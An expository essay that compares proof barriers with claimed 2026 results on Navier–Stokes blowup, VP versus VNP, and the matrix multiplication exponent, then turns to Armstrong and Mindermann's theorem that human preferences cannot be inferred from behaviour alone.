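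The barrier does not cover proofs that use finer properties of the true nonlinear term. For example, Luis Escauriaza, Gregory Seregin and Vladimír Šverák proved that a flow without an external force cannot blow up while the integral of |u|³ stays bounded. Unlike the energy, this integral is unaffected by rescaling in three dimensions. Their proof rewrites the equation in terms of vorticity, then bounds the nonlinear term at each point by the solution and its first derivatives. The averaged equation does not generally allow such a bound. Other mathematicians have used special algebraic properties of B to construct smooth solutions with large initial velocities that vary slowly in one direction, and Tao notes that this method also avoids the barrier.

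The barrier does not apply to proofs of blowup either, whereas the oracle results rule out relativizing proofs of both P = NP and P ≠ NP. But a proof of blowup also needs to use something specific about B, because the properties B shares with every B̃ do not imply blowup. If every filter multiplies every wave by zero, B̃ disappears and leaves the heat equation, which has the same energy identity, satisfies the same upper bounds and never blows up.

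Tao's counter-model suggested to him how the true equation might behave, whereas the two oracles gave no hint about whether P equals NP. In the blog post he wrote that he was increasingly inclined to believe that the true equation blows up, though only for a very small set of initial velocities. It seemed that a real fluid might be able to reproduce the energy cascade in his construction.

### Partial regularity

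Another approach to global regularity, called partial regularity theory, is to show that any singular points form a very small set and then to keep lowering the bound on the set's size. In 1982 Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg proved that, for a suitable class of generalized solutions, the singular points cannot fill even a curve in space and time.

*Partial Regularity and Blowup for an Averaged Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equation* (Coiculescu, 2023) extended Tao's barrier to this approach. Coiculescu defined a class of nonlinear operators, including the true B, by properties such as energy cancellation, correct scaling and certain upper bounds. He proved that, for any operator in this class and friction of strength α between 1 and 5/4, the singular points at the moment of blowup form a set of dimension at most 5 − 4α. At α = 1.2, for example, the dimension is at most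 0.2, while a curve has dimension 1.

Coiculescu then adapted Tao's construction to find an averaged operator in the same class whose equation still blows up. So the properties that are enough to prove partial regularity are not enough for full regularity, even when the bound on the singular set's dimension is close to zero. He concluded that refining the theory would not settle the question without using more specific features of the true equation. His theorem about the size of the singular set does not cover ordinary friction, α = 1, so for the original problem his result is strong evidence against this approach but not a complete barrier.

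### A plan to build a computer out of fluid

Tao also proposed a programme for making the true equation blow up. He suggested building logic gates out of an ideal fluid, which is incompressible and has no friction, perhaps using thin sheets of vortex motion in place of the solid parts of a mechanical computer. If the gates could tolerate small errors, they could be combined into a machine that makes a smaller and faster copy of itself, as the circuit in the averaged equation does. People have already built self-replicating patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules.

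The true equation gives the designer much less freedom. Tao could choose which interactions to keep in the averaged equation, but a real ideal fluid carries its vortex lines with it and conserves helicity, which limits the possible gates. He thought the main mathematical problem would be to design the gates and prove that they tolerate errors. Assembling them would then be more like software engineering, possible in principle but perhaps extremely complicated.

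### OpenAI's proof with an external force

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of blowup for the true Navier–Stokes equation with an external force. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents found the proof under the direction of mathematicians at the company. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

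OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth force can make the velocity of a fluid initially at rest become unbounded at time 1 while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The force acts within a bounded region and for a limited time. This establishes alternative C. The motion also stays within a bounded region, so repeating the flow periodically through space establishes alternative D.

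One can make any velocity and pressure satisfy the equation by substituting them in and defining the external force as whatever is left over. But if the velocity blows up, the leftover force usually does too. OpenAI had to find a flow in which the terms that blow up cancel so completely that the force and all its derivatives stay smooth through time 1.

The flow is built around a shrinking vortex. Let τ be the time remaining before the blowup, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Up to constant factors, the core of the vortex has radius τ^(1/2), height τ^(1/2−h) and speed τ^(−1/2−h). Its volume is about τ^(3/2−h). Its energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so it is about τ^(1/2−3h). If we ignore h, then at τ = 10^(−6) the radius is about 1/1,000, the speed about 1,000 and the energy about 1/1,000. The core gets faster while its energy goes to zero,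 which is possible only because the equation is supercritical.

The exponent h makes the core slightly longer and faster than exact rescaling would, so the integral of |u|³ over the core grows like τ^(−4h). If h were 0, the integral over the core would stay bounded. Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that a solution without a force cannot blow up if the integral over the whole domain stays bounded.

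Fluid in the central part of the core spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upward on one side of a thin layer and downward on the other. Moving inward makes the fluid rotate faster, like a skater pulling in their arms. Friction carries some of the angular momentum back out, but the inflow brings in enough to keep the rotation speeding up.

The leftover force would become infinite in the ring-shaped region around the core, where the vortex has to join a gentler outer flow. OpenAI cancels the infinite part by adding rapidly oscillating pulses to the velocity. A pulse's velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the pulse can still carry momentum. When fluid moving outward rotates faster than average and fluid moving inward rotates more slowly, both carry angular momentum outward. OpenAI chooses the pulses so that this transport supplies exactly what the background flow lacks.

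An exponentially small external force starts each pulse, and the shear around the vortex makes the pulse grow exponentially. The same shear gradually shortens the pulse's wavelength until friction damps the pulse out. The proof uses two families of pulses because it has to correct both the rotation and the motion along the axis. The pulses occur on smaller and smaller scales as the blowup approaches. Further corrections remove the remaining infinite terms.

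OpenAI's proof is quite different from the programme Tao proposed. OpenAI lists his averaged equation among earlier results, but its proof contains no fluid computer and no machine that copies itself in separate steps. The vortex shrinks continuously while keeping nearly the same shape. In Tao's averaged equation, a structure of width ℓ has only about ℓ^(5/2) of time left before the blowup, too short for friction to matter. OpenAI's vortex has about ℓ² of time left when its radius is ℓ, so friction in the radial direction stays as important as the inflow, and the proof has to balance the two. Both constructions use exponential growth to turn a tiny disturbance into a large one at a chosen time.

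Gasarch (2026) notes in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that the announcement led to a priority dispute with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, who had derived closely related results. OpenAI has said it will not try to collect the prize money.

Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. More generally, he argues that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. His argument is a good reason not to treat the Lean check as a check of the written paper, but it gives much less reason to doubt the theorem, because a formal proof of the right statement is valid regardless of the accompanying text.

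Another objection was to the external force. Howlett's *Scientific American* article, *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, described it as a controversial loophole in the prize rules. The official statement explicitly allows a force in alternatives C and D, so the proof meets one of its conditions. But the proof left open whether a fluid could blow up without one, which is the case that Tao's barrier concerns.

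### Blowup without a force

This question stayed open for about ten more weeks. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used AI heavily to prove blowup for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations without an external force. Their proof, which has a Lean formalization, shows that global regularity is false.

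Mathematicians had been pursuing two main routes to this result. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed one of them for flows with an external force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, summarizes the idea by writing the equation as N(u) = f, where u is the velocity and f is the force. The construction starts with a smooth flow u_lo that solves the equation with a smooth force. It then adds a finer and faster-varying correction u_hi for which N(u_lo + u_hi) is very close to N(u_lo), so the force barely changes. Repeating this with ever finer corrections can make the velocity blow up while the total force stays smooth.

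In early September Alpöge and Buckmaster used a variant of this method to prove blowup with a smooth force for three simpler equations, including the Euler equation, which is the Navier–Stokes equation without friction. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that the coarser part of the flow amplifies the finer part exponentially, until the finer part dominates just in time for the next stage. The finer part has almost no effect on the coarser part in return. The timing resembles that of his 2014 circuit, but here the external force absorbs the errors left at each stage.

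The other route, which Tao (2026) called the more "mainstream" approach, starts with a computer search for a flow that seems to blow up. The day before OpenAI's announcement, three other researchers reported using a neural network to find a promising candidate for the Euler equation, but they had not proved that an exact solution existed nearby. OpenAI then published *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*, which proves blowup without a force, and Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu later wrote a readable proof of their own.

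The November proof for Navier–Stokes followed this second route. Alpöge and Buckmaster first computed an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeatedly turns into a smaller and faster copy of itself. They then proved that an exact solution with the same behavior exists near the approximate one.

A computer calculation can contribute to a proof like this if it includes bounds on its errors. For example, 1.414² is less than 2 and 1.415² is greater than 2, so the square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. Interval arithmetic extends this to large calculations by replacing each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. The abstract of a talk Buckmaster gave in July 2026, reposted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes how to use interval arithmetic to turn numerical solutions of fluid equations into proofs of blowup.

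The November proof is closer to Tao's programme than OpenAI's proof is, in that its flow makes smaller copies of itself without outside help. But a numerical search found a flow that does this copying directly, so nobody had to design logic gates.

Tao's barrier was correct, but the proofs it excluded and the proofs it left open were all attempts to prove global regularity, which is false. For twelve years an optimist could have read his theorem as advice to look for a regularity proof that used finer properties of B, but no such proof existed. Tao's other suggestion, that the counter-model might show how a real fluid blows up, turned out to be more useful. When a barrier rules out proofs of only one answer, it is worth considering whether that answer is wrong.

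Whether blowup is common is a separate question. Tao pointed out in 2014 that even a successful construction would apply only to very special initial velocities and tiny variations of them. Most flows might still stay smooth forever, and he expected a proof of this to require methods from probability.

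## Permanent versus determinant and matrix multiplication: barriers checked against the answers

On 23 and 24 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-generated proofs that settled two of the oldest problems in algebraic complexity theory, which studies how many additions and multiplications a calculation needs. Researchers had already proved barriers for both problems, so we can now compare the barriers with the answers.

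### The permanent and the determinant

The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n×n matrix, both have one term for each way of choosing n entries with exactly one in every row and every column. The determinant adds half of these terms and subtracts the other half, while the permanent adds them all.

This difference in signs greatly affects how much computation is needed. A 20×20 matrix gives about 2.4 × 10^18 terms, but Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. It works because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. The permanent has no such property, and the best known methods for it take about 2^n steps for an n×n matrix.

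A matrix of zeros and ones can record which workers can do which jobs, with a row for each worker, a column for each job, and a 1 wherever the worker can do the job. Its permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Leslie Valiant showed that calculating the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

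Valiant also asked whether the permanent could be rewritten as the determinant of a somewhat larger matrix. For 2×2 matrices, replacing b with −b is enough, since the new determinant is ad + bc. For 3×3 matrices, no change of signs works, and the smallest matrix that works is 7×7. For n×n matrices, the best general construction has size 2^n − 1. In 2004 Thierry Mignon and Nicolas Ressayre proved that the size must be at least n²/2. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a cubic lower bound among the company's October results.

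### VP and VNP

An algebraic circuit builds a polynomial from variables and constants using addition and multiplication gates. VP is the class of polynomial families that have polynomially many variables, polynomial degree and circuits of polynomial size. The determinant is in VP. (Gaussian elimination uses division, but another algorithm avoids it.)

VNP contains the families of the form f(x) = Σ g(x, e), where g is in VP and the sum runs over all strings e of polynomially many zeros and ones, so it can have exponentially many terms. For example, the 2×2 permanent, ad + bc, is the sum of g = e·ad + (1 − e)·bc over e = 1, which gives ad, and e = 0, which gives bc.

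Valiant proved that the permanent is complete for VNP over any field in which 1 + 1 is not zero. Over these fields, VP = VNP exactly when the permanent has polynomial-size circuits, which makes VP versus VNP an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

Progress on lower bounds had been slow. In early November 2026, the best lower bound for general circuits computing an explicit polynomial with t variables was still on the order of t log t, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026). Stronger bounds were known only for restricted circuits. For example, *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) records that the permanent has no polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits over any field.

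### Algebraic natural proofs

Many algebraic lower bounds work by testing a polynomial's coefficients. For example, ax² + bxy + cy² is a constant times the square of a linear expression exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. For the polynomial xy, b² − 4ac is 1, so xy does not have this form.

An algebraic natural proof has the same form. It uses a test polynomial D whose variables stand for the coefficients of the polynomial under study. D is zero for every polynomial with small circuits and nonzero for the one that the proof shows to be hard. D must also have a circuit whose size is polynomial in the number of coefficients. A polynomial in ten variables with degree up to 10 has 184,756 coefficients. Largeness, the condition that many other functions also pass the test, is automatic because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere.

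Two groups independently proposed this definition and the corresponding barrier in 2017: Michael Forbes, Amir Shpilka and Ben Lee Volk; and Joshua Grochow, Mrinal Kumar, Michael Saks and Shubhangi Saraf. No suitable D exists if no easily computed test can distinguish the coefficients of easily computed polynomials from random coefficients, much as efficient algorithms cannot distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones.

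This barrier had weaker support than Razborov and Rudich's, because no standard cryptographic assumption implies it. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk proved it only for several restricted kinds of test. In 2020 Prerona Chatterjee and four coauthors found evidence against it when they proved that efficient tests exist that are zero for every polynomial in VP with small integer coefficients. The permanent also has small integer coefficients, all 0 or 1. It remained unknown whether such a test could show that the permanent is hard.

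The barrier would cover a large family of methods based on matrix rank. These methods arrange a polynomial's coefficients in a matrix and show that its rank is higher than a small circuit could produce. A matrix has rank below r exactly when all its r×r subdeterminants are zero, and determinants have small circuits, so each subdeterminant can serve as D.

### Geometric Complexity Theory

Around 2000 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed Geometric Complexity Theory as a way to attack P versus NP, with the permanent and the determinant as the first target. They considered the set of all polynomials that one can obtain from the m×m determinant by linear changes of variables, together with the limits of such polynomials. If the n×n permanent lies outside this set, it can't be written as an m×m determinant. (Its degree is n rather than m, so one first multiplies it by a power of an extra variable.)

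They planned to show that the permanent lies outside the determinant's set by comparing symmetries. The permanent has a similar set of its own, and representation theory splits the polynomial functions on each set into basic types. If some type occurred for the permanent's set but not for the determinant's, the permanent would have to lie outside the determinant's set.

In 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such type exists once m is at least n^25. This plan therefore cannot prove a lower bound above n^25, whereas Valiant's conjecture requires one above every polynomial. Their theorem relies on no unproved assumptions, but it does not cover a finer version of the plan, which would count how many times each type occurs.

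### The proofs that VP ≠ VNP

Anthropic released its proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic showed that the n×n permanent needs circuits of size 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω allows for an unknown constant factor. Aaronson reported that OpenAI's exponent was on the order of (log n)^(5/4). He added that Anthropic's bound is also a lower bound on the size of any determinant equal to the permanent.

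These bounds grow faster than every polynomial, though far more slowly than 2^n. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound would be n^10 at n = 2^1,000 and n^100 at n = 2^1,000,000. According to Zhou, OpenAI released a stronger bound the next day, with an exponent on the order of (log n)²/(log log n)². Under the same assumptions, that bound would be about n^2,500 at n = 2^1,000,000.

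Rank arguments have trouble with general circuits because a circuit can combine pieces that split the variables in different ways. Suppose x, y, u and v are vectors of 1,000 variables each. A circuit can calculate (x·y)(u·v) with 3,999 gates. If the coefficients are arranged in a matrix with a row for each pair of x and u variables and a column for each pair of y and v variables, the rank is 1,000,000. If the rows stand for x and y and the columns for u and v, the rank is 1. A high rank for one split therefore doesn't prove that a polynomial is hard to compute. Zhou explains that a small circuit breaks into terms of low rank, but different terms may need different splits, so a lower bound has to account for many splits at once.

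Anthropic's proof does this with a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that compares tables of coefficients using numerical scores. Fortnow writes that the theory divides the proof into two cases. A rank argument handles one and a diagonalization handles the other.

Aaronson wrote the day after the release that the two companies' proofs seemed similar to him, with a difficult "compression" step followed by a diagonalization. He thought the diagonalization should be what lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. A diagonalization constructs one polynomial that no small circuit can compute, and it need not provide an efficient test for hard polynomials in general. The constructed polynomial doesn't have to look like the permanent. If it is in VNP, Valiant's completeness theorem would turn a small circuit for the permanent into a small circuit for the constructed polynomial,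 so the permanent must be hard too.

Aaronson expected a similar explanation of how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but he did not yet know it. One of his readers asked whether such a barrier exists.

Nobody yet knows whether the barrier to algebraic natural proofs is real. If it is, the new proofs avoided it, but otherwise someone may still find a simpler proof that uses an efficient test. The barrier was a good guide to the kind of method that would work, because diagonalization was already the best-known way around natural proofs, as in Williams's theorem about ACC circuits.

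The 2016 theorem about Geometric Complexity Theory also still holds, but it had little to do with the outcome. Fortnow notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, and he could not say what this means for the programme's future. Anyone who took the theorem as a reason to try the finer version of the same plan would have missed the proof that worked.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

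The usual way to multiply two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so one can divide each large matrix into four blocks and apply the same method repeatedly to the blocks. For n = 1,024, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, or about 282 million.

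The exponent ω is the infimum of all numbers τ such that O(n^τ) arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two n×n matrices. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. ω can't be less than 2, because the product has n² entries. Many researchers believed that ω = 2, although opinions came down to "a sense of how the world should be", according to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021).

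From the late 1980s, the record upper bounds on ω came from the laser method. It starts with an identity for computing several overlapping matrix products with few multiplications, usually one due to Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. Taking a high power of the identity and setting some variables to zero leaves many independent matrix products, whose number and size give a bound on ω. By August 2026 this method had lowered the bound to 2.371177.

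### Limits on the laser method

In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the standard analysis of powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd identity could not bring the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.3725. Later researchers got below that figure by removing an inefficiency in the standard analysis. But the 2015 paper also covered a much broader class of variants and showed that none could get below 2.3078, and none has done so.

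*Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018), a post on Lipton's blog, describes two papers with still more general limits. One concerns the tensor (a three-dimensional table of coefficients) for adding numbers modulo q. When q is a prime or a prime power, a method of the usual kind that starts from this table can't prove a bound on ω below

ω_q = 2 ln q / ln γ, where γ = (1 − z^q) / ((1 − z) z^((q−1)/3))

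and z is the number between 0 and 1 that makes γ smallest. At q = 3 the limit is about 2.168. The other paper proved that an even broader family of methods could not reach 2, without giving a figure for how close they could get.

Josh Alman soon proved that no method starting from a Coppersmith–Winograd tensor could show that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is below 2.168, however it transformed the tensor. Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam (2018) explained such limits in *Barriers for Fast Matrix Multiplication from Irreversibility*. They showed that if converting independent multiplications into some tensor and back loses a fixed proportion of them, a method that passes through that tensor can't prove that ω = 2.

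### How polynomial multiplication reached 9/4

OpenAI proved ω < 2.258 in September 2026 and ω ≤ 9/4 in October, using a different starting point, the multiplication of polynomials. Its proof did not construct an algorithm, but *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an explicit one.

The main trick is to compute several products with fewer multiplications. Suppose we want to multiply a number A by p1, p2, p3 and q. Let z and ε be formal symbols.

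1. Form E1 = p1 − z·p2 + εz·q and E2 = p2 − z·p3.
2. Multiply each by A.
3. Add A·E1 and z·A·E2. The terms with p2 cancel and leave A·p1 + εz·A·q − z²·A·p3.
4. Read off A·p1 and A·p3 directly, and A·q after dividing by ε. Then recover A·p2 from A·E1, ignoring the term with ε.

Two multiplications have given four products. This saves nothing when A and the others are single numbers, because E1 and E2 each have two coefficients. With longer polynomials, Pass obtains c + 2 products from c multiplications while making each polynomial only one coefficient longer. For example, 300 multiplications by polynomials with 101 coefficients give 302 products with polynomials of about 100 coefficients. (For one of the products only the middle coefficients come out, which is enough.)

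Pass repeats the trick in 2d variables and exchanges the roles of the two inputs and the output, so that all three dimensions of the matrix problem shrink together. In each full round, the size of the matrices it can handle grows by a factor of about (1 + 2/c)^(4d), and the number of multiplications by about (1 + 3/c)^(6d). For large c, the exponent is therefore close to (6 × 3)/(4 × 2) = 9/4. Pass's exact formula gives 2.367 at c = 10, which already beats the laser method's record, and 2.261 at c = 100. The algorithm's constants are too large for practical use.

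All the limits on Coppersmith–Winograd methods were correct. The 2.3078 limit showed that reaching 9/4 would require a method outside the family it covered, and OpenAI's method was outside that family.

### A barrier at exactly 9/4

Later in October, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved a barrier for the new technique. They wrote OpenAI's argument as five basic ingredients, such as the fact that polynomials can be multiplied efficiently, plus a few rules for combining them. They gave every problem expressible in these terms a numerical score, and showed that no ingredient or rule can produce a problem with a higher score than the one it started from. Since r separate multiplications score r and an n×n matrix product scores n^(9/4), no combination of the ingredients can multiply n×n matrices with fewer than about n^(9/4) multiplications.

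The score was a counter-model because it only had to be consistent with the five ingredients, and some other technique might have violated it. Proving a lower bound requires a score that no technique can violate.

### Why no method can do better

Lower bounds had been weak until then. According to slides by Landsberg, rank methods had raised the bound from Strassen's 3n²/2 multiplications in 1983 to 2n² − n in 2013. The slides also list barrier theorems showing that such methods can improve these bounds very little. In one of these, Klim Efremenko, Ankit Garg, Rafael Oliveira and Avi Wigderson proved that rank methods can never show that multiplying n×n matrices needs more than 8n² multiplications, so these methods cannot prove ω > 2.

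OpenAI's proof of 24 November shows that ω is exactly 9/4, so n×n multiplication always needs at least n^(9/4) multiplications, which is more than 8n² whenever n is above 4,096. The rank barrier was correct, so the proof had to use a different kind of score. The proof is 111 pages long, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

Strassen's theory describes which scores are acceptable. Among other conditions, converting one problem into another by linear maps must never raise the logarithm of the score (the log-score), the log-score of a combined problem must be the sum of its parts' log-scores, and r separate multiplications must have a log-score of log r. So if r multiplications are enough for a q×q matrix product, the product's log-score is at most log r.

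OpenAI used geometry to find such weights. A matrix multiplication problem has three parts, the two input matrices and the output. Each pair of parts shares an index with q possible values. The construction places the three parts at three points in a space and gives each shared index a weight of log q times the distance between its two points. For r separate multiplications of numbers, all three parts share a single index with r possible values, and its weight depends on the space.

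Zhou describes the space that gives the answer. It is a tripod with three arms of length 1, and the three parts sit at the tips:

1. Any two tips are a distance of 2 apart, so the q×q matrix product costs 6 log q.
2. In this space, an index with r values that all three parts share costs (8/3) log r.
3. If r multiplications are enough, then (8/3) log r is at least 6 log q, so r is at least q^(9/4).

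Dividing every price by 8/3 gives r separate multiplications the required price of log r. Three points in flat space would give only r ≥ q², because the distances between them add up to exactly twice the price of the common index. The hard part of the proof is defining prices for all other problems so that every condition holds.

The same methods determine the exponent for multiplying an n×n^k matrix by an n^k×n matrix. It is 2 when k is at most 1/2 and 1 + k + 1/(4k) for larger k, which gives 9/4 at k = 1. Zhou also used geometric prices to give another proof that VP ≠ VNP. He showed that for problems with m parts in which every pair shares an index, the exponent of the circuit size grows without limit as m increases.

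The barrier that Amanov and his colleagues found therefore gave the right value of ω a month before anyone proved it. Inferring ω from the barrier would have been risky at the time, because the earlier limits of 2.3725 and 2.3078 also came from careful analysis of the best technique then known, and both were too high. Alman's limit of 2.168 was correct but turned out to rule out nothing that was possible, since no method can get below 2.25.

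The older limits all ruled out proofs that ω = 2, which now looks significant because ω = 2 is false. Tao's barrier for Navier–Stokes also ruled out proofs of a false result. Researchers could reasonably blame the methods, since each theorem covered only certain starting points. But Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalled that he had always been skeptical of colleagues' extreme confidence in ω = 2, because he saw no strong argument for it.

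### Prospects for P versus NP

VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. Fortnow explains that the closest Boolean analogue of VP ≠ VNP is the claim that polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, with depth on the order of (log n)², cannot count the solutions to NP problems. VP ≠ VNP does not imply even this claim, which is weaker than the claim that NP problems lack polynomial-size circuits.

One reason is that an algebraic circuit must produce one particular polynomial, whereas a Boolean circuit only has to give the right answers on zeros and ones, where x² and x are the same. Algebraic circuits are also easier to analyze. We can test whether one computes the zero polynomial by evaluating it at random numbers. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 gives zero with probability at most 1% if each variable is chosen at random from 10,000 values. The corresponding question for Boolean circuits is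 whether any input produces a 1, which is NP-complete even for circuits of depth two. Fortnow concludes that the new result provides no technique for handling "the full power of computation".

The geometric methods give only a weak bound for Boolean circuits. The bound that Zhou extended to encodings of satisfiability has the form N(log N)^η, where N is the input length and η is a small positive number. He lists proving a bound of N^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero, as an open problem for explicit languages in NP.

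Experts disagree about what comes next. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he now felt, "for the first time ever", that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. He was more shocked by the proof that ω > 2 than by the exact value of ω, because he had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Eight days later, Fortnow, who does not expect a proof in his lifetime, wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that there are no good approaches to the problem. He compared setting language models to work on it to getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. A reader replied that AI might soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that people could once have said the same about the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved. But Fortnow had pointed out in October that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems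 it was given.

The lack of a good approach is weaker evidence than it used to be, because in October nobody had published a promising way to prove ω > 2 either. Fortnow's technical objection is harder to answer. A proof of P ≠ NP has to avoid the relativization, natural proofs and algebrization barriers all at once. It also has to work for Boolean computation, where the methods that settled VP versus VNP have not yet produced a lower bound of even N^1.01.

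## Inferring human values from behaviour

The barriers described so far limit what a proof can establish from the facts it uses. The corresponding limit in alignment is on what a system can learn from the evidence its developers give it. The closest parallel to the two oracles of 1975 is a theorem about inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer what people want from what they do.

The method looks for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey the method alongside a similar one from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a Google Maps project that fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips. The project improved the quality of recommended routes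 by 16 to 24%.

Both fields assume that people choose the best action for their goals, apart from variations that look random to an observer. But people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked whether a system could infer both people's goals and their mistakes from behaviour alone.

### Three explanations of one habit

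They explain behaviour by a pair. The reward function describes what the person wants, and the planner is the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Suppose Ann can take the stairs or the lift, and she always takes the stairs. Let R be the reward function that gives 1 for the stairs and 0 for the lift. At least three pairs fit:

- A rational planner, which picks the action with the higher reward, combined with R.
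- An anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lower reward, combined with −R. The stairs are now worth −1 and the lift 0, so Ann takes the stairs.
- An indifferent planner, which takes the stairs whatever the rewards are, combined with a reward of 0 for both.

An AI choosing for Ann should pick the stairs if she is rational and the lift if she is anti-rational. If she is indifferent, the choice doesn't matter.

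Watching Ann in other buildings won't help us choose between the three explanations, because each can be extended to any number of situations. Let π be her policy, the complete list of what she would do in every situation. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that makes the reward function compatible with the policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore its input and always output that policy. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

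Ann may prefer the stairs, prefer the lift or not care. A planner assigns one of two actions to each preference, so there are 2^3 = 8 planners and 24 pairs of preference and planner. Seeing her take the stairs eliminates 12 pairs but leaves four planners for each preference. If all 24 pairs were equally likely at the start, each preference still has a probability of 1/3.

Hedging doesn't protect an AI well either. Suppose the right choice is worth 1 to Ann and the wrong one −1. If the AI always chooses the stairs and she prefers the lift, she loses 2 compared with the right choice. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 on average whichever she prefers, and no strategy guarantees a smaller average loss. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that in general, whatever the AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible.

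### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Theorems like this often stop mattering once we treat simpler explanations as more likely. An anti-rational Ann sounds contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to exclude her. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argued as follows:

1. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
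2. A short program can turn a description of the behaviour into a degenerate pair, such as the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the highest immediate reward.
3. These degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the behaviour, so they are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

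For example, suppose the shortest description of someone's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits and each conversion adds at most 100 bits. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100.

A similar argument shows that simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. Given any compatible pair, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back. The new pair produces the same behaviour, and the change adds very little to the program. As with the two oracles, the two pairs match on everything the method uses but lead to different conclusions.

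All of this is proved for programming languages in which the conversions are short. But the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair. The usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation 200 bits longer is 2^200 times less probable. If the pair that people would endorse were the simplest, it could still be far more probable than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that it is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they label this a conjecture.

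Their reasons are plausible. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and their answers vary with culture and the order of the questions. A pair that matches human judgement must therefore include information that isn't in the behaviour. Nobody can prove the conjecture yet because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

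Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs stay simple when the measure includes running time as well as program length. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function.

The same argument applies to physics, but it is less of a problem there. We can split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and a "law" that simply outputs the whole history is almost as simple as the shortest explanation. Both versions predict the same events, so it matters little which we choose. The choice matters more for human values, because an AI that acts on −R will do very different things from one that acts on R.

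### Adding assumptions about rationality

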